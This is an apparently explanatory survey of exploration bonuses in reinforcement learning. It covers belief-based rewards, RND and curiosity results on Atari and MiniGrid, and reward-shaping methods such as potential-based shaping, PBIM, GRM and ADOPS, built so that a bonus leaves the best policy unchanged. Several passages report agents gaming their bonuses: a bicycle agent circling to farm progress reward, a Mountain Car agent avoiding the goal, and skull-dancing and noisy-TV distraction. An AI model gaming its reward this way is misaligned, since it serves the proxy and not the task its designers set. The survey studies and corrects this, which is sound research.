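Rewards based on changes in the agent's beliefs do better on the alarm. Viteri and colleagues test four of them: information gain, the squared change in the agent's probabilities (Brier gain), the absolute change, and the squared change in the square roots of the probabilities (Hellinger change). With any discount factor below 1, all four are highest for agents that inspect.

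They then separate the four with another choice. The environment contains four hidden bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. One option reveals all four at once. The other reveals three of them, one at a time, and never reveals the fourth. Without discounting, the definitions give these expected totals:

| Reward | All four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 bits | 3 bits |
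| Squared change | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Absolute change | 1.88 | 3.00 |
| Hellinger change | 1.50 | 1.76 |

If the bonus is the absolute or Hellinger change in the agent's beliefs, the agent can earn more while learning less, because many small updates can add up to a larger bonus than one big update from the same evidence. With information gain or squared change, the average total bonus depends only on where the agent's beliefs start and end, so splitting the evidence into steps earns nothing extra on average.

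Viteri and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many possible environments and the agent gives each one some probability, a strictly more informative policy always has a higher total information gain and a higher total squared change. The theorem doesn't cover the alarm, because the alarm has infinitely many possible delays. In an endless run without discounting, every policy gains exactly two bits of information on average, since an agent that plays either hears the alarm or becomes ever more confident that it won't ring. Inspection provides the answer sooner, so it has an advantage only if the run is finite or later rewards count for less.

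A second theorem covers any set of environments. Viteri and colleagues list experiments that an agent could perform, measure how badly a policy's record simulates each one, and subtract a weighted sum of these errors from 1. This score always rises when a policy becomes strictly more informative, but no general algorithm can calculate it. In some environments, no policy learns everything. For example, if the agent can read only one of two hidden bits, it can choose which one to read but can't learn both.

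They also tried computable versions of this score in 22 sets of four or eight environments. In 18 of the sets, policies that minimised the average simulation error over three steps were better at simulating the hardest four-step experiment than policies that maximised squared change. In two sets they were worse. This is weak evidence, because the researchers chose the comparisons after looking at the cases. An earlier test with criteria fixed in advance produced no wins over squared change.

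## What do experiments show about when bonuses help and when they hurt?

Viteri and colleagues built an environment in which seeking novelty makes the agent miss the most informative choice. In many video games, however, a player who keeps seeing new things is usually making progress. Bonuses became popular through such games, above all *Montezuma's Revenge*.

### RND on the hard games

Burda and colleagues trained RND agents on six hard-exploration games, for about 2 billion frames each. For comparison, they trained PPO without a bonus and an agent whose bonus was the error of a forward model. The table gives average final scores.

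| Game | RND | No bonus | Forward-model bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| *Private Eye* | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| *Venture* | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| *Gravitar* | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| *Solaris* | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| *Pitfall!* | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" describes RND as the first known method to beat the average human at *Montezuma's Revenge* without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. The best agent often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms. One long run visited all 24, finished the level once and reached a best score of 17,500.

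RND also clearly beat plain PPO in *Venture* and *Private Eye*. Its lead in *Gravitar* was not consistent, the two were about equal in *Solaris*, and neither found a positive reward in *Pitfall!* All six games were chosen because they are hard to explore, and the bonus made a large difference in three of them.

Even in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent can make some progress without a bonus. Burda and colleagues note that a random agent picks up the first key every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room every few million. Several methods without special exploration had already reliably reached about 2,500 points, so RND's contribution was the score above that.

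### Agents that never see the score

An RND agent trained on the bonus alone consistently found more than half the rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge*. It also scored points by collecting the keys it needed to open doors to new rooms. But its scores were not consistently high, because the bonus stopped rewarding it for picking up an object once doing so had become routine.

In a large-scale study of curiosity, Burda and colleagues found that most agents trained only on a bonus got better at Atari games during training. *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, shows why. Each brick that disappears scores points and also leaves a less familiar pattern. When the player runs out of lives, the full wall returns, which the agent has seen many times and can easily predict. The agent therefore earns more bonus by keeping the ball in play, which is also how it scores points.

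Death works the same way in many games, because it sends the player back to the familiar beginning. The experimenters hid the end of each episode from these agents, but the agents learned to avoid dying anyway. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent trained with 2,048 parallel copies of the game discovered 11 levels and defeated bosses. In a two-player version of *Pong*, where one curious agent controlled both paddles, the rallies became so long that they broke the emulator.

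Burda and colleagues suggest that much of this success comes from how games are designed. Designers who want to keep people playing put new scenery and challenges along the way to the goal, so curiosity leads players forward, and the bonus has a similar effect on an agent. But even in some games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, curious agents could do worse than random play. There is less reason to expect novelty and progress to coincide in environments that weren't designed to entertain players.

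The same study briefly tested the bonus together with the task reward in five Atari games with sparse rewards. With a weight of 0.01 and no tuning, the bonus improved the score in four of them.

### Dancing with skulls

Once the RND agent had collected all the task rewards it could reliably get, it often started interacting with hazards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues call this "dancing with skulls" and saw similar behaviour in *Pitfall!*.

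They suspect that the agent does this because dangerous states are hard to reach and therefore rare in its experience. The predictor network has trained on few examples of these states, so its error on them remains high. An ordinary novel state becomes familiar after enough visits, but an agent that usually dies soon after reaching a state collects examples of it slowly.

The forward-model agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge* and scored 400, far below PPO without any bonus. The experiment used sticky actions, a standard setting in which the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the one the agent chose. Near a doorway, the model couldn't predict whether the next step would take the agent into the other room, so its prediction error never went away. This is the noisy-TV problem in an ordinary game, with sticky actions as the source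 of the noise.

RND also failed to solve a puzzle in the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* because its bonus was too small. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key disappears after opening one door. To finish the level, the agent has to save two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on nearer doors that give an immediate reward. The bonus for saving keys didn't make up for the lost reward, so the agent rarely found the solution by chance.

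### One learner, four bonuses, sixty games

By 2019, researchers had reported many improvements on *Montezuma's Revenge*, but they had used different learning algorithms and amounts of training. To remove these differences, Ali Taïga and colleagues added each bonus to the same agent, Rainbow, and trained each version for 200 million frames. Rainbow combines several improvements to the deep Q-network (DQN), an earlier algorithm that learns Q values from a replay buffer. The experimenters tuned every bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge* and used the same settings on other games.

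They tested RND, Pathak and colleagues' curiosity module, and pseudo-counts from two density models, PixelCNN and the simpler CTS. They also tested NoisyNets, which explores without adding a bonus to the task reward. A noisy layer multiplies its input by the usual weight matrix W plus a second matrix multiplied by random numbers, which makes the agent's choices vary.

*On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to 60 games. It is the full version of the same study, which appeared at a conference in 2020. The next table gives its scores for the seven hard-exploration games after 200 million frames.

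| Game | ε-greedy | RND | CTS pseudo-counts | NoisyNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 780 | 5,199 | 5,028 | 2,435 |
| *Private Eye* | 26,039 | 19,422 | 5,277 | 4,340 |
| *Gravitar* | 1,999 | 1,246 | 1,442 | 1,338 |
| *Venture* | 1,592 | 1,555 | 1,356 | 1,646 |
| *Solaris* | 1,793 | 1,684 | 1,623 | 3,025 |
| *Freeway* | 33.6 | 33.7 | 33.6 | 33.9 |
| *Pitfall!* | −5.3 | −1.8 | −6.5 | −15.7 |

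The bonuses helped greatly in *Montezuma's Revenge*, although RND did little better than the older pseudo-counts. In the other six games, neither bonus in the table had a clear advantage over ε-greedy, and both did much worse than it in *Gravitar*. Researchers originally classed these games as hard because DQN with ε-greedy scored poorly in them, but Taïga and colleagues point out that stronger learning algorithms can score well.

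Across all 60 games, RND's average score was higher than ε-greedy's in 25, lower in 34 and tied in one. CTS scored higher than ε-greedy in fewer than a third of the games. Many of these differences are too small to mean much, but the overall results agree with Taïga and colleagues' finding that the bonuses helped in a few games and hurt about as much in others. NoisyNets beat ε-greedy in 44 games.

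Bonuses again helped in *James Bond*, supposedly a game where they hurt. All four scored between 840 and 1,169, compared with 722 for ε-greedy.

The paper also gives scores from earlier in training, which suggest what kind of drift is involved. RND fell steadily further behind in the shooting game *Chopper Command*, while CTS learned very late in the tank game *Robotank* but was catching up.

| Frames | *Chopper Command*: ε-greedy | RND | *Robotank*: ε-greedy | CTS |
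|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 2,495 | 914 | 22.5 | 1.8 |
| 50 million | 6,438 | 2,087 | 62.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 million | 9,813 | 2,306 | 62.4 | 13.8 |
| 200 million | 12,578 | 2,675 | 64.7 | 34.3 |

The *Robotank* results look like distraction, which wears off as the bonus fades. The *Chopper Command* results fit a bias that more training doesn't remove, although an agent stuck in a poor policy for another reason would produce the same scores. When Taïga and colleagues extended training to a billion frames, scores kept rising in the easy games, but in the hard games only RND in *Montezuma's Revenge* benefited.

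These results are several years old, and they leave out RND's other techniques, including the kind of normalisation that Yuan and colleagues found almost all bonuses need. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* later tested RND with PPO on 61 games, along with a method that adjusts the bonus weight during training. Many newer comparisons use grid worlds instead, where experimenters can run more trials and see exactly where the agent goes.

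### What bonuses do to behaviour in MiniGrid

*The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni, 2025) compared four bonuses in MiniGrid. A count-based bonus explored best when the agent received a compact description of the squares around it. When the agent saw images instead, the count had to use SimHash codes, and the bonus did much worse. Performance fell less with a bonus for acting unpredictably, measured by the entropy of the policy.

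In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) adapted this design to study how much a bonus changes the agent's final behaviour. They chose mostly maps that PPO could learn from the task reward alone, because in many earlier experiments the agent learned nothing without a bonus, so there was no normal behaviour to compare with.

The experiment compared an agent with no bonus to six agents that used a count-based bonus, the entropy bonus or the curiosity module. Each bonus was tested in its original form and with generalised reward matching (GRM), a correction designed to leave the best policy unchanged. Each agent trained ten times on each of five maps, with β tuned by hand between 1 and 0.000001 for each map and method.

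Bonuses helped most on the two DoorKey maps, where the agent has to find a key and open a door to reach the goal. On the small map, all three original bonuses led to earlier success, and the count-based bonus was the fastest. Without a bonus, two of the ten runs failed and the average final reward was about 0.78, compared with about 0.95 for a run that learned the task. Applying GRM to the bonuses slowed learning. On the large map, agents learned the task only with the count-based bonus, in four of ten runs with the original version and six of ten with GRM.

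In FourRooms, where the agent's starting position and the goal change every episode, every agent with an original bonus earned less reward than the agent without one, though the count-based agent was only slightly worse. All the agents covered about the same share of the map, so the bonuses didn't increase exploration. Recordings of their movements showed that the entropy and curiosity agents spent too long searching inside rooms instead of moving on to the next one.

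Results were mixed on the other two maps. In an empty room, most bonuses sped up learning slightly, but the curiosity module did not. In RedBlueDoors, where the agent has to open two doors in the right order, the agent without a bonus learned the task in eight of ten runs. The count-based and curiosity agents learned it in all ten, but the entropy agent settled on a poor policy. The count-based agent learned it in only seven runs with GRM.

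These differences are small for ten runs. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has about a one in nine chance of succeeding ten times in a row, so ten successes against eight could easily be luck. The length of training is also unclear, because the paper gives three different figures for it (20.48 million, 10 million and 2 million frames). Its settings of 1,000 rounds, 16 parallel copies and 128 steps per round multiply to 2.05 million. If the 2 million figure is right, the agents that failed on the large DoorKey map may have needed more training, since Kayal and colleagues trained for 40 million steps.

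### Different is not always worse

To measure how bonuses changed behaviour, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues let each trained agent move around for 5,000 steps on each of ten layouts and counted its visits to every square. For each square, they took the absolute difference between this count and that of the agent without a bonus, then added up the differences and divided by 5,000. This policy divergence is 0 if the two agents visit each square equally often and 2 if they never visit the same square. A value of 0.4 means that 20% of the agent's steps would have to be on different squares to match the visits of the agent without a bonus.

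| Bonus | DoorKey (small) | Empty | FourRooms | RedBlueDoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count-based | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Entropy | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Curiosity module | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Count-based with GRM | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Entropy with GRM | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Curiosity module with GRM | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

An agent's divergence can be high because the bonus improved its policy. In the empty room, the agent without a bonus sometimes took a route with an unnecessary turn, while the entropy agent's route was almost perfect, and this difference raised the entropy agent's divergence to 0.77. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues conclude that bonuses mostly led to policies closer to the ideal, with FourRooms as an exception.

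The table also doesn't show how far two agents without a bonus differ from each other, which is a crucial comparison. In RedBlueDoors, the chosen β for both the entropy bonus and the curiosity module was 0.000001, yet the agents with these bonuses had the highest divergences on that map. Such a small bonus is very unlikely to have made so different a route the best policy. The differences may come from chance during training. Another possibility is that the training code, which Villalobos-Arias and colleagues adapted from *DEIR*, may normalise advantages as *DEIR* did. If so, even a tiny bonus would steer the agent until it found its first task reward.

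GRM reduced the divergence in only five of the 12 comparisons. This doesn't contradict its guarantee, which applies to the best possible policy, because an agent trained for a limited time may not reach that policy with or without a bonus.

### The same bonus under different task rewards

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* provides a more controlled test because it changes the task reward while keeping the map, the learning algorithm and β the same. In one task, the agent has to cross a grid along an invisible path that stays the same throughout an episode. A wrong step sends the agent back to the start, so it has to find the path by trial and error and remember it.

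The paper compares several kinds of network memory, including GRU, a standard design, and RetNet, a newer one that did much better here. The bonus in the table below is E3B, which rewards the agent at every step according to how much the observation differs from earlier ones in the same episode. The numbers are average success rates over ten training runs.

| Task reward | RetNet alone | RetNet with bonus | GRU alone | GRU with bonus |
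|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 16% | 56% | 14% | 18% |
| Success, minus a small penalty for each wrong step | 0% | 55% | 0% | 17% |
| Success, plus payment for progress along the path | 75% | 61% | 31% | 18% |
| Success, plus payment for re-entering known squares | 7% | 55% | 3% | 18% |

The penalty of 1/128 per wrong step didn't change the best policy, but without a bonus the agents stopped trying to find the path. The bonus got them searching again. It also helped when the extra rewards were unrelated to learning the path. It hurt only when the task already rewarded progress. How often the agent is rewarded therefore matters less than whether the rewards help it learn what it needs to.

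The harm also depended on the type of bonus. NovelD, which rewards an observation only the first time the agent sees it in an episode and only if it is more novel than what came before, left RetNet's success rate at 78% when the task rewarded progress. It raised the success rate with GatedDeltaNet, another type of memory, from 67% to 82%.

### Was β wrong?

A badly chosen bonus weight β can explain some of the harm in these experiments. RND and CTS had been tuned on *Montezuma's Revenge*, so Taïga and colleagues tested this explanation by retuning them on five games that are mostly easy to explore. Scores rose on those five, but neither bonus did better on other easy games. They conclude that tuning on *Montezuma's Revenge* did not cause the harm.

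Their test leaves room for doubt because the best weights, 0.00005 for RND and 0.0001 for CTS, were the smallest they tried for each method. An even smaller weight might have done less harm. They also used a single β for all 60 games, although the scale of raw bonuses varies between games and, as *Scheduled Intrinsic Drive* found, even within a single run.

The MiniGrid experiments tuned β for each map, but this doesn't settle the question either. The range included values close to zero, so ideal tuning should have found a weight that did about as well as no bonus in FourRooms. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues describe their tuning as non-exhaustive. With so few runs and such variable reward, it is easy to pick a β that did well by chance.

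In other cases β matters little. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026) trained a language-model agent on a simulated chemistry task. Halving or doubling β affected how quickly and stably the agent learned, but its final performance was similar. Removing the bonus lowered its final performance. In the invisible-path task, GRU did not do well at any β tested over a tenfold range, while RetNet's success rate rose from 30% to 47.5% as β increased.

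### Was the learner too weak, or too strong?

A bonus may look useful only because the learning algorithm is poor. On *Venture*, for example, PPO scored 0 without a bonus and 1,859 with RND, while Rainbow scored 1,592 without a bonus and 1,555 with RND. The two studies used different amounts of training, but Rainbow evidently didn't need RND to find the rewards. Stadie and colleagues had tested bonuses with the older DQN on 14 games, which they picked because earlier methods struggled with them. DQN learned significantly faster with the bonuses than with ε-greedy exploration.

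Taïga and colleagues think that Rainbow's replay buffer may already provide some of the benefit of a bonus. The buffer prioritizes experiences from which the agent still has a lot to learn, so the agent can train on a rare event many times without returning to it. This explains why a bonus might be redundant, but not why it would make the agent worse. Rainbow could still have improved, since NoisyNets beat ε-greedy in most games. NoisyNets may have done better because it doesn't change the reward, but it also changes the network, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of leaving the reward alone.

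An agent can also be too weak to benefit from a bonus. In the invisible-path task, an agent without memory succeeded in 6% of episodes without a bonus and almost never with E3B, because it explored more but couldn't remember what it found. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* found that weaker networks benefited more in a MiniGrid task where the agent sees an object near the start and has to remember it to choose the right turn at a distant junction. GRU, RetNet and a third network did no better than chance without a bonus, and E3B raised their success rates by 42 to 48 percentage points. Mamba-2, which already did better than chance without the bonus, showed no clear gain. The bonus helped the better networks more in the invisible-path task because the hard part was remembering the path, whereas the hard part of the MiniGrid task was learning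 to look for the object at all.

The best type of bonus also changes from test to test. In *ARM-FM* (2025), the curiosity module consistently beat RND and ensemble disagreement on DoorKey maps. But the module's inverse-model features had done badly in the noisy test by Hou and colleagues.

### Did the goals really conflict?

The agent's behavior gives the clearest evidence that bonuses can conflict with the task. An agent that moves back and forth between two rooms because it can't predict its own steps collects bonuses but scores lower on the task. The skull dance is a less clear case, since the agent had already collected every reward it could get reliably. But it still had to avoid the skull to keep playing, and the dance took time it could have spent looking for new rewards.

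The invisible-path experiment also suggests a conflict between the bonus and the task, because the same bonus that helped RetNet under a sparse reward hurt it when the task reward also rewarded progress. However, the bonus weight β was the same in every condition, and a smaller β might have prevented the harm. These two explanations partly overlap, since any conflict becomes negligible if β is small enough.

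A single bonus weight β can't always solve the problem, though. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the RND agent received too much bonus for jumping over skulls and too little for saving its keys. Lowering β would make the skulls less attractive but also make the keys even less worth saving, and raising it would have the opposite effects.

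## Can a bonus be rewritten so that it never changes the best policy?

A designer can change the form of the bonus, rather than its weight β, so that the policies with the highest total reward are exactly the best policies for the task for any β. Such a bonus is called optimality-preserving. Researchers can convert most ordinary bonuses into this form, but an agent may explore much less with the converted bonus than with the original.

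### Additions that cancel along a path

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved the basic result in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, the training system adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the task reward. In effect, the agent receives the potential of each state when it arrives and pays it back when it leaves. This method is called potential-based shaping.

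Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁) and the next contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel, and the same happens for every later state. Only −Φ(s₀) remains if the path goes on forever, the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1. The agent is already in s₀ when it makes its choice, so it loses the same amount whichever action it takes:

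new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

If two actions are worth 5 and 3 and the state's potential is 4, their new values are 1 and −1, so the first action is still better by 2.

Without the cancellation, an agent can keep collecting a naive bonus for progress by moving in circles. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) recounts the case of an agent that learned to ride a bicycle and received a bonus for moving towards a goal. It rode in small circles, collecting the bonus whenever it was moving towards the goal. The table shows one lap of an invented circle with four positions. The naive bonus is 1 for every step towards the goal, the potential is higher closer to the goal, and γ is 0.9.

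| Potential before | Potential after | Naive bonus | Naive bonus, discounted | Potential-based addition | Addition, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.1 | −0.891 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.729 |

The naive bonus is worth 1.9 per lap, or about 5.5 if the agent circles forever. The potential-based additions sum to zero, so the agent gains nothing from them by circling.

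Ng and colleagues also proved that if an added reward depends only on the transition and doesn't have this form, then in some environment the best policies for the combined reward are not the best for the task. A designer who wants a guarantee for every environment, without knowing its rewards, therefore has to use a potential.

"Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations" suggests using the optimal value of each state as its potential. The best action in any state then has a new value of 0 and every worse action has a negative value, so the agent can recognise a mistake without looking far ahead. This helped in a grid world, but a designer who already knew the optimal values would have little need to train an agent.

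### Why novelty doesn't fit the original theorem

The theorem assumes that each state has one fixed potential, but novelty changes as the agent learns. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Bahrpeyma (2026), also points out this mismatch. Suppose a designer used 1/√n as the potential, where n includes the current visit, and updated the count before the agent left. The agent might receive 1 for arriving at a new state and lose only 0.71 on leaving, so some of the bonus would never cancel.

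Devlin and Kudenko (2012) showed that a potential may change over time if the agent pays back the same number it received. This repairs the middle of the path, but the end can still cause trouble. In a task with episodes, the additions from step t to the end at step N sum to

γ^(N−t)Φ_N − Φ_t,

where Φ_t is the potential at step t. If Φ_N varies, the agent can profit by ending the episode in a state with a high potential. Grześ (2017) solved this for potentials over states by setting the final potential to zero.

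Bonuses such as RND depend on the agent's whole training history, not just its current state. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, extended the theory to potentials that can depend on anything. They proved that the best policies stay the same if the expected value of the expression above doesn't depend on the action the agent takes at step t. Each of the two terms may depend on that action, provided the effects cancel.

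### Paying the bonus and taking it back

Potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM) adds the bonus to the reward as usual, then subtracts the total on the last step of the episode. With γ = 1, bonuses of 3, 1 and 2 are followed by −6. After the agent has received the 3 and the 1, the remaining terms sum to −4 whatever it does next. If the next bonus were 50 instead of 2, the final term would be −54, and the remaining sum would still be −4.

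When γ is below 1, the penalty that cancels the bonuses has to be larger than their sum, because it comes later and the agent discounts it more. With γ = 0.9, the same three bonuses are worth 3 + 0.9 + 1.62 = 5.52 at the start, so a penalty three steps after the start has to be 5.52/0.729, or about 7.57.

The proof needs two assumptions:

- Each episode ends, since otherwise the agent never repays anything.
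- The bonus is "future-agnostic", meaning that the bonus at one step doesn't depend on actions the agent takes later. Count-based bonuses, the curiosity module and RND all qualify, but empowerment generally doesn't.

A large final penalty can teach the agent, for a while, that places near the end of an episode are bad, which is especially unhelpful if the episode ends at the goal. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tested a normalised version that subtracts the average bonus from earlier training. If that average is 2, bonuses of 3, 1 and 2 become 1, −1 and 0, which add up to zero, so no final penalty is needed.

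Generalized reward matching (GRM), which Forbes and colleagues introduced in the longer paper, lets the designer choose when the training system subtracts each bonus it has given. A matching function specifies what fraction of the bonus to subtract at each later step. The fractions for any bonus must add up to 1, and no part of a bonus may be subtracted before the bonus is given. The bonus must again be future-agnostic. The version they tested subtracts each bonus D steps later, or at the end of the episode if that comes sooner. The table shows the rewards for the earlier example with γ = 1.

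| Method | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original bonus | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| GRM, D = 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| GRM, D = 2 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| PBIM | 3 | 1 | 2 | −6 |

When the delay D is 0, repayment is immediate, so there is no bonus. When D is as long as the episode, GRM is the same as PBIM. Forbes and colleagues prove that GRM covers every potential-based addition that meets their condition, so a designer who wants something outside GRM can't use potentials.

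### How the delay affects learning

If the bonus is subtracted only after a long delay, the agent is slow to learn that the bonus adds nothing to its total return. Forbes and colleagues intend this, because they want the agent to pursue novelty in the short term. If it learns too soon that the bonus cancels out, it stops exploring before it has solved the task.

With a delay of one step, the rewritten bonus has the opposite weakness and discourages the agent from spending time in novel areas. If γ = 0.99, the agent loses 1.0101 one step after receiving a bonus of 1. In an area where every step gives a bonus of 1, it therefore gains 1 on entering and then loses about 0.01 per step for as long as it stays. This loss is larger in more novel areas.

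Forbes and colleagues tested these methods on a MiniGrid DoorKey map, using a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a bonus of β/n for the nth visit to a position within an episode. With β = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, the original bonus makes it worthwhile to delay reaching the goal. A one-step delay lowers the discounted goal reward by at most 0.005, while another step on a square that the agent has already visited three times earns 0.025/4, or 0.00625. The table shows the results for these settings. All the rewritten bonuses are normalised except the one marked otherwise.

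| Method | Training steps before convergence | Average episode length afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | did not converge | 634.8 |
| Original bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| PBIM | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| PBIM, not normalised | did not converge | 634.7 |
| GRM, D = 10 | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| GRM, D = 1 | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

The GRM agent reached the goal in about 38 steps, compared with 62 for the agent with the original bonus, and it learned much faster. The PBIM agent took 51 steps, even though its best possible policy was the same as the GRM agent's. However, each row apparently comes from a single training run with 16 copies of the environment in parallel. The agent without a bonus failed completely here, but it learned the task when γ was 0.99 and finished in 35.9 steps on average, so the failure might not recur in another run.

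A second test used a short cliff-walking task that the agent could learn without any bonus. Plain Q-learning found the best route, which takes 13 steps, after about 500 episodes. Agents with the original RND bonus needed about 4,000 episodes to earn similar rewards. Of the agents with rewritten bonuses, only those with D = 1 found the best route in every run. In this task, rewriting the bonus limited the harm, but using no bonus worked at least as well.

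### Potentials that can only rise

PBIM takes back everything the agent earned for exploring during an episode. Lidayan and colleagues object that this is the wrong treatment for a bonus that represents the value of information, because what the agent has learned is still useful in the next episode. Their alternative, the BAMDP potential function, gives a potential φ(h) to the agent's entire history h and adds

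γφ(new history) − φ(old history)

at each step. To convert a bonus, the designer takes the quantity it measures, such as the number of different states visited so far, and uses that quantity as the potential.

Any such function preserves the best learning algorithm, which matters when a designer uses an outer algorithm to produce another learning algorithm. Lidayan and colleagues tested this with agents that had ten pulls on two slot machines, one paying out 10% of the time and the other 90%. They gave the outer algorithm a bonus for every agent that kept pulling whichever machine had paid out first. When added directly to the reward, the bonus produced agents that stuck with a bad machine after one lucky win. When used as a potential, it sped up training and still let the outer algorithm find the best strategy.

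In ordinary reinforcement learning, the potential must also never fall and must have an upper limit. Over an episode of N steps, the bonuses sum to γ^N times the final potential, minus the initial potential. The initial potential is the same for every policy, so a policy can gain only by raising the potential before the episode ends. In a maze of 1,000 squares, a potential that counts the squares visited so far can rise by at most 1,000 over all of training. After its last rise, the agent's policy gains nothing from the bonus.

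The theorem therefore guarantees that, for any margin ε, there is a point in training after which a policy that maximises the total reward is within ε of the best for the task. It gives no bound on how long this takes. The proof also assumes that all episodes have the same length. If an episode ends early, the training system has to add the remaining potential-based rewards at the final step, as if the agent had continued without learning anything new.

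Lidayan and colleagues tested the idea in a version of Mountain Car where the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal, for up to 200 steps. They compared three ways of rewarding distance from the bottom of the valley, with ten training runs for each:

- A raw bonus for the current distance helped the car climb higher early in training. The agent eventually learned to avoid the goal, because reaching it would end the supply of bonuses.
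- An ordinary potential equal to the current distance preserved the best policy but didn't speed up learning. Each time the car rolled back to build up speed, the agent lost what it had gained on the way up.
- A potential based on the greatest distance so far helped the agent reach the goal sooner, and it didn't learn to avoid the goal. Rolling back cost nothing extra, since the record stayed where it was.

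They smoothed the record so that one lucky climb didn't use up the whole reward. When the agent reaches a new maximum, the potential moves only halfway towards it, so repeating the climb still earns some reward.

This is good evidence for the form of the bonus, but Lidayan and colleagues designed the potential for this task, using the knowledge that climbing either side of the valley helps the car reach the goal. A general novelty bonus wouldn't have this advantage.

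Prediction error is harder to convert because it can rise as well as fall. Lidayan and colleagues split it into two parts. One is an ordinary potential equal to the error of a fixed model in each state. The other is a rising potential equal to the best accuracy the agent's dynamics model has reached so far on a fixed set of transitions. In their eight-state noisy-TV environment, this combination helped the agent find the task reward faster, whereas the original bonus led it to watch the TV.

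However, the fixed model's errors were set by hand: 0 in the starting state, 1 in the next three states and 3 in the four farthest, which included the one with the reward. The errors therefore led the agent in the right direction from the start. The test shows that an agent with the converted bonus can avoid the TV, but not that a learned model's errors would be as helpful.

### What the guarantee doesn't cover

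All these proofs are about the best policy, which the agent may never learn. The bonus, before it was rewritten, might at least have led the agent to the task reward.

A perfect planner would have no reason to respond to a bonus that later losses fully cancel. Suppose the potential is the number of different levers an agent has tried, training isn't divided into episodes, and γ is 0.9. Trying a new lever adds 0.9 to the reward immediately. It also raises the potential by 1, which lowers the reward by 0.1 at every later step, and the discounted total of those losses is exactly 0.9. The bonus helps a real agent only because the agent notices the gain before it learns about the losses.

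Wiewiora (2003) made the related point that adding a potential over states is equivalent to starting the agent with different value estimates. A good potential gives the agent a useful hint about where to go first, but this is much weaker than a bonus that keeps rewarding the agent for exploring until it has found something.

The benefit is unreliable even in simple environments. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues found that GRM slowed learning on a small DoorKey map, despite its success on the map above.

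### Correcting the bonus only when it changes the choice

Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, proposed ADOPS, a method that doesn't require bonuses to be cancelled out later. It allows the total bonus to depend on what the agent does, as long as the ranking of actions stays right for the task. For example, adding a second copy of the task reward preserves the best policy, but no form of GRM can express it. This doesn't contradict the converse that Ng and colleagues proved, because the ADOPS correction uses information about the task reward.

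ADOPS needs separate value estimates for the task reward and the bonus, which RND's two value heads can supply. For each action, the training system calculates

gap = (V_task + V_bonus) − (Q_task + F + γV_bonus(s′)).

The first bracket is the total value of the current state under the agent's current policy. The second is the total value of taking this action, where F is the original bonus and s′ is the next state. The correction follows two rules:

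- If the action is worse for the task than the current policy (Q_task < V_task), its total must stay below the state's total. If it doesn't, the training system lowers the bonus until it does, by a tiny margin ε.
- If the action is at least as good for the task, its total must not fall below the state's total. If it does, the training system raises the bonus by the gap.

In every other case, the bonus stays as it is. In an invented example, a state has a task value of 5 and a bonus value of 2, so its total is 7.

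| Action | Q_task | Original bonus | Later bonuses | Total | Corrected bonus | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4 | 6 | 1 | 11 | just under 2 | just under 7 |
| Right | 4 | 1.5 | 1 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| Up | 6 | 0 | 0.2 | 6.2 | 0.8 | 7 |

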